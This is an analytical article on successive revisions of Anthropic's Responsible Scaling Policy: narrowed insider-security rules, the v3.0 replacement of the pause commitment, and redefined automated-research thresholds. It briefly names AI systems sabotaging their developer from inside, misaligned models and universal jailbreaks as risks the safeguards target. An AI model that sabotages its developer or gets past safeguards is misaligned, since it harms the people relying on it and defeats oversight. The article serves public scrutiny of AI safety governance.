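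Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "ASL-4". Since v2.0 it has meant a set of safeguards, which Anthropic had barely described, so Lovely's original sentence was literally correct. The employee was using the older sense, in which a level is also a class of dangerous models, and Anthropic had described at least one ability of that class in CBRN-4. Lovely was right about the promise itself, because testing Opus 4 before release, though a real safeguard, does not meet a commitment to define the tests before continuing to train.

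Whether Opus 4 would have broken the old rule is less clear. A reader on another forum asked whether Anthropic had technically complied with it, since the company had not determined that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. The answer depends on whether being unable to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold counts as triggering the old ASL-3 tests, which Anthropic had designed to trigger early. Either way, the rule was no longer in the policy when Anthropic released the model.

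Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can take it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, telling Obsolete that "we have a defined process in place" that requires board approval and consultation with the LTBT. Lovely was not reassured, because TIME had reported that the LTBT would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in all. One LessWrong commenter thought it would be fair to treat the policy as a provisional statement of good intentions, but not as a promise.

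### Which employees v2.2 left out

The second amendment changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers theft by Anthropic's own employees, among others. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means staff working for or under pressure from a foreign government.

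In the new footnote, Anthropic promised controls only against "basic insider risk". Anyone who has permanent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights", or "can request time-limited access", counts as a sophisticated insider and falls outside the standard. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, since it describes an employee's access and not their skill. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the groups in scope, so a reader who skips the footnote will think the standard covers all employees.

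Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that calls for ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it worries about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thinks a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's protections, is more likely to lead to this than theft, and that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model does not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, it worries mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights.

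Neither reason fits easily with the rest of Anthropic's position. In the report on its new protections, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that is central to its concerns about weapons. One thief could also pass a model on to many users, so the small number of possible thieves is not very reassuring. And the main safeguard Anthropic requires at AI R&D-4 is a standard against theft, which is odd if theft hardly matters at that level.

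### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt criticised the change the day after Opus 4's release. He disputed that it was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees it covered. Anthropic had not explained what it meant by systems that process model weights. He thought the change could cover a large share of the technical staff if the phrase included every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface.

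He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees and still be highly protected against organised criminals, who remain in scope. Hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access. Anthropic's actual protections may go further than the policy requires. Anthropic reported that anyone seeking access to the weights needs a second person's approval, and that this makes a single compromised account less dangerous. The same control should hinder a dishonest employee acting alone. Greenblatt's point still holds for the written standard, which no longer requires Anthropic to stop such an employee.

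The change might also make it harder for staff to hold the company to account. An easy way for a security-minded employee to judge Anthropic's defences is to consider whether they could personally steal the weights. Under v2.2, Anthropic would not be in breach of the policy just because an employee with access could do so.

Greenblatt worried more about how long ASL-3 security would have to suffice. Anthropic need not move to ASL-4 until a model can substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI progress. He guessed that the second condition might mean roughly a fivefold speed-up in AI research, and that Anthropic might be slow to measure it. Long before then, a model able to do a junior researcher's job would be valuable to a less careful developer or a hostile government. He thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security. The two amendments compound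 each other, because v2.1 set ASL-3 as the security level for automated researchers and v2.2 then lowered what ASL-3 requires.

The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the rule. The policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic cannot show that a model is below the threshold. He asked why Anthropic would change the standard a week before the release if the measures it had ready met the old one.

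Greenblatt himself offered some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or it might have found a gap in a late security review and covered it for a few days. The policy allows interim measures that give the same level of assurance, if the chief executive and the RSO approve them. Anthropic might also have reached its decision about the model's abilities only after 14 May, though Greenblatt hoped not, because that would leave barely a week before release. Anthropic has publicly explained why it thinks the narrower standard is enough, but not why it adopted it that week. The suspicion is reasonable, but there is no direct evidence of a breach.

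Greenblatt did not think a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 would be a big deal, and he considered the new standard defensible for the CBRN-3 threshold. He guessed that if nobody took any precautions with current models, the expected toll would be around 50,000 deaths a year, which is serious but not a threat to humanity's survival. He also wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the same threshold, with much weaker protections, and he gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes. In a later comment he added that strict security slows research, for example if a second person has to inspect every command that touches the weights. He still objected to how much outsiders had to take on trust.

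Lovely thought the insider change was a more significant retreat than the one he had reported.

### What "quietly" means in each case

Lovely and Greenblatt both used the word "quietly". It could mean that Anthropic did not publish a change, published it without drawing attention to it, or announced an update without mentioning what the public had lost.

Anthropic published both versions, so the charge of secrecy fails. Stein-Perlman quoted the log entry about the ASL-4 promise when v2.1 came out, almost two months before Lovely's article.

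In the ASL-4 case, Anthropic announced the update but left out the promise it had removed. Its updates page summarised v2.1 in three points: the new CBRN threshold, the split in the AI R&D threshold, and the new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds. In the change log, Anthropic also mentioned the promise that this last commitment replaced, but it omitted this from the updates page. The October 2024 omission was worse, because Anthropic left what it had removed out of the change log as well. A strict reader could say that this fell short of the promise in v1.0 to note any update.

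Anthropic disclosed the substance of the insider change but did little to publicise it. It wrote on the updates page that v2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, gave its reasons in the log and supplied a redline. However, it did not explain on the page that "sophisticated" includes anyone who can request access. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections eight days later, it said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It mentioned "more sophisticated insider threats" only as an area for further work and did not say that it had just removed them from the standard. The longer report does list sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

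Lovely suggested in Obsolete that Anthropic should clearly flag any change important enough to need the LTBT's approval. That rule would not work, because Anthropic must consult the LTBT on every change but never needs its approval. A simpler remedy would be for Anthropic to publish a redline with every version and list the commitments it removed or narrowed alongside those it added.

### Do cloud providers' staff count?

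In late 2025 the insider footnote became part of another argument on LessWrong, about whether the ASL-3 Security Standard covers cloud providers' staff. When Anthropic runs its models on another company's machines, some of that company's employees may be able to access the weights.

The policy can be read two ways on whether Anthropic must protect its models from a cloud provider's employees. "Corporate espionage teams" are in scope, and Anthropic must document that its models meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Together, these provisions could mean that Anthropic has to be highly protected against a cloud provider's employees who try to steal a model for their own company. But the footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process the weights, and does not specify who must employ the insider. If the definition covers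 a partner's staff, the people best placed to steal a model from a cloud provider are out of scope, as are their counterparts at Anthropic.

Anthropic holds that the standard applies wherever it deploys its models. In its May report, it wrote that partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including protections against insider threats, code review by more than one person and approval for access. But since v2.2 the standard has not covered Anthropic employees with access to the weights, so Anthropic's answer leaves open whether a cloud provider must be able to protect the weights from its own employees who have access.

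## The 2026 replacement of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions required Anthropic to stop training or hold back a model whenever its safeguards fell short of the policy's requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits Anthropic to delay in only a few situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing. It also commits Anthropic to publish much more about its safety plans and the risks of its models.

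### What Anthropic now promises

The centre of v3.0 is a table with two lists of safeguards for each dangerous ability. The first list is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second is what it thinks every leading developer should do, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" this list by itself.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
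|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make far worse weapons | Protections of ASL-3 strength across more uses; advice to policymakers on early detection | The same argument for stronger attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
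| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better attack testing | A strong argument covering users, thieves, insiders and misaligned models, probably with security near SL4 |

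SL4 is the second-highest level on RAND's scale of protection for model weights. The last row shows how much the policy changed. Under v2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic now recommends this kind of security to the industry, and for its own part promises research projects on how to achieve it.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains Anthropic's more detailed goals, which the company will grade in public but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic can change these goals, though it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it has failed to meet them. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Outside review is required only if a report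 both covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the automated-research threshold) and omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions.

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they cover two scenarios:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has a highly capable model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
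- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

If a careless competitor is close behind or ahead, Anthropic has promised no delay at all.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers together. If one company pauses to build safeguards and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote in v3.0 that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

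In its announcement, Anthropic added that it had hoped its thresholds would work as alarms, and that clear evidence of a dangerous model would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that it was high either. Meanwhile, governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for later levels also looked very hard for one company to build. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

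Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 security is "currently not possible" to show how hard the later safeguards might be. The example is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous abilities.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a brief based on the magazine's report.

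Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a longer explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. In his account, the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators could adopt, and create agreement about the risks. He thinks they partly achieved the first goal, since Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks are stronger than they would otherwise have been.

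Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the abilities requiring ASL-4 safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model against state-backed attackers by then unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down about as much. He doubted that others would follow, and he thought that pausing alone while the evidence was still ambiguous would look like "crying wolf". He also felt that the old rules distorted risk assessment, because staff knew the consequences of declaring a model over a threshold.

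The argument is much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of several weeks, in which Anthropic would lose far less of its position. Some LessWrong commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also objected that Anthropic treated politics as something it couldn't influence. One wrote that if incentives were forcing the company to drop protections, it should say so loudly and tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender answered that publishing risks, listing the safeguards the whole industry needs and inviting outside reviewers were ways to build support for regulation.

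### Was the promise ever unconditional?

The brief on TIME's report says Anthropic had promised never to train or release a model unless it "could guarantee in advance that safety measures were adequate". The first policy did not use those words, and it required stronger protections only after a test had triggered them. The brief's wording is closer to the v2.0 change log, where Anthropic restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". "Guarantee" is too strong for either version, but the brief is right that Anthropic had made its progress depend on its own safeguards.

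Karnofsky argues that the commitment to pause always had exceptions. METR's original post suggested that a company might continue scaling if others' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and the company had exhausted other ways to stop them, provided it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. He adds that Anthropic's policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

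The idea that the pause commitment had always depended on competitors fits v2.0 better than v1.0. The v2.0 footnote on competitors allowed weaker safeguards, whereas the v1.0 emergency exception was for something like a rogue state. Both were exceptions, so Anthropic's safeguards applied unless it invoked one. v3.0 reverses that default, and Anthropic delays only if it has evidence that a particular scenario holds. In v3.0, Anthropic also describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with a commitment that had always depended on them.

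Much of the anger on LessWrong was about what Anthropic's staff had said. One commenter reported that employees had told him on "more than a dozen occasions" that the policy was binding and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He said the most they had conceded was that the policy would change as they learned more. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments to him he described as consistent. Another reader was less sure and quoted Karnofsky's earlier piece on "if-then" commitments, where he wrote that companies would delay if needed. Karnofsky pointed to a later passage in the same piece that suggested an escape clause in case competitors did not comply.

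A defender of the policy said that v1.0 had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that Anthropic's ability to change those conditions was a separate matter. The first commenter replied, "That's not how commitments work," arguing that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards in a living document, but thought that dropping the if-then structure broke a promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. These are reports of private conversations, so outsiders can't check them. But Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had committed itself to a unilateral pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

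### What v3.0 did to trust in the earlier revisions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Karnofsky in the first of two posts called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he thought it had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. In the second post he called v3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

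The research group GovAI was milder. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a rather negative first reaction, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic likelier to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On a closer reading, GovAI became more positive. It concluded that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection, and it valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports, although both still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

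Karnofsky sees the policy's history as a process of learning from design flaws, which is also how Anthropic had explained its 2024 changes to testing. He came to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed, and he wants people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that change is bad. Critics see the same history as proof that the conditions for a pause were never real, because Anthropic's leaders would rewrite any condition they did not want to meet.

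Karnofsky's post adds two facts to the disputes over the 2025 updates. He had been pushing for the change behind v3.0 "for about a year", so an influential member of staff was arguing for it at around the time Anthropic was issuing amendments it called minor. He also says staff had disagreed about whether the ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. This gives some support to Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the rule on insiders because it could not meet the broader one, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic was ever in breach.

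### A threshold redefined twice

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. In v3.1, it redefined the automated-research threshold and said it might pause even outside the scenarios in Appendix A. In v3.2, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In v3.3, it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. In v3.4, it changed the automated-research threshold again and narrowed guaranteed access to completely unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. v3.4 was still the latest version when the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed the policy on 6 November.

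The research threshold matters most because it determines which models count as highly capable. In February, Anthropic kept the idea behind v2.0's 1,000x figure. The idea was two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has dramatically accelerated. The second applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI (two years' progress in one), and automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference.

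In July, Anthropic added a second comparison, under which progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose that rate was 9x a year, and that progress is now 20x a year but would have slowed to 4x without AI. This counts as a doubling under the April comparison, because 20x is more than the 16x that two years at 4x would produce. It doesn't under the July comparison, because two years at 9x would produce 81x. Anthropic also now requires further acceleration to seem "likely", whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" lead there.

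Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes, the trend may just continue. That is a fair reason for a threshold about runaway progress, but it is less convincing for the safeguards attached to the threshold. A model that makes a laboratory twice as fast as it would be without it would be worth stealing even if overall progress were flat.

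### Whether Anthropic had crossed it

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already argued that the February report, Anthropic's first assessment under the new policy, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that its models did not meet the threshold. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", according to an article on Webull. In the private version of the report, Anthropic was more doubtful, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than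 too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The tighter definition had taken effect only a week before 15 July.

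Outsiders have little chance of checking this. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as development around twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's test differs slightly, comparing progress with what it would have been without AI's help and with the fastest earlier period.

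Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than METR, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She also noted that Anthropic had written in its share-offering filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to have. The definition allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

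In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the August report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The July revision looks a little like that, but the November statement does not, because Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have redefined it a third time.

### What follows from crossing it

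Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. Under v3.4, Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by February 2027, must discuss the fact that the threshold was met and whether Anthropic follows its own recommendations for the industry. If the report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, at least one outside reviewer must see each section with almost nothing removed, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. Anthropic must also ask for public comments within 30 days. METR's November review covered only one section.

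The LTBT may also gain a more important role. If Anthropic decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with its competitors, both the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report.

Basing the decision on future models creates a problem. The rule on outside review applies to a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, while the November statement is about the expected pace of progress. Anthropic could therefore argue that no current model is highly capable and that the required review can wait. Appendix A is broader, since its first scenario includes a model Anthropic "will imminently develop".

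Whether Anthropic must delay then depends on its view of its competitors. Its argument for v3.0 assumes that they are close enough to overtake it, and if so, the first scenario does not apply because Anthropic lacks a significant lead. The second requires strong evidence that all of them are careful. The policy sets no test for a "significant lead" or a "strong argument", and the RSO decides how to interpret it. Anthropic may therefore have reached the point that once called for much stronger security without being required to delay.

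### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's defence

In October, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he thought were inconsistent with its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list and reprints Dario Amodei's reply. In the two items about the policy, Calvin objected that Anthropic had, in v3.0, abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and had created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Anthropic had described that framework in its February announcement as a way to meet new legal requirements.

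Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible practices are possible, and that it can do this much better when it is a leader in the field. He conceded that some of Calvin's other examples were mistakes, but argued that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports two of these decisions, holding back Anthropic's Mythos model for four months and turning away companies controlled from China.

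The Mythos delay supports Amodei's defence of Anthropic's character more than his defence of v3.0. It shows that Anthropic will sometimes wait when no rule requires it to. But the company stayed at the frontier despite waiting for months, which makes it harder to see why the policy could not include a limited promise to wait.

A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Unlike the promises to delay in Appendix A, this wait does not depend on what competitors do.

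The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was unimpressed by the offer, which he compared in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous stage, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days.
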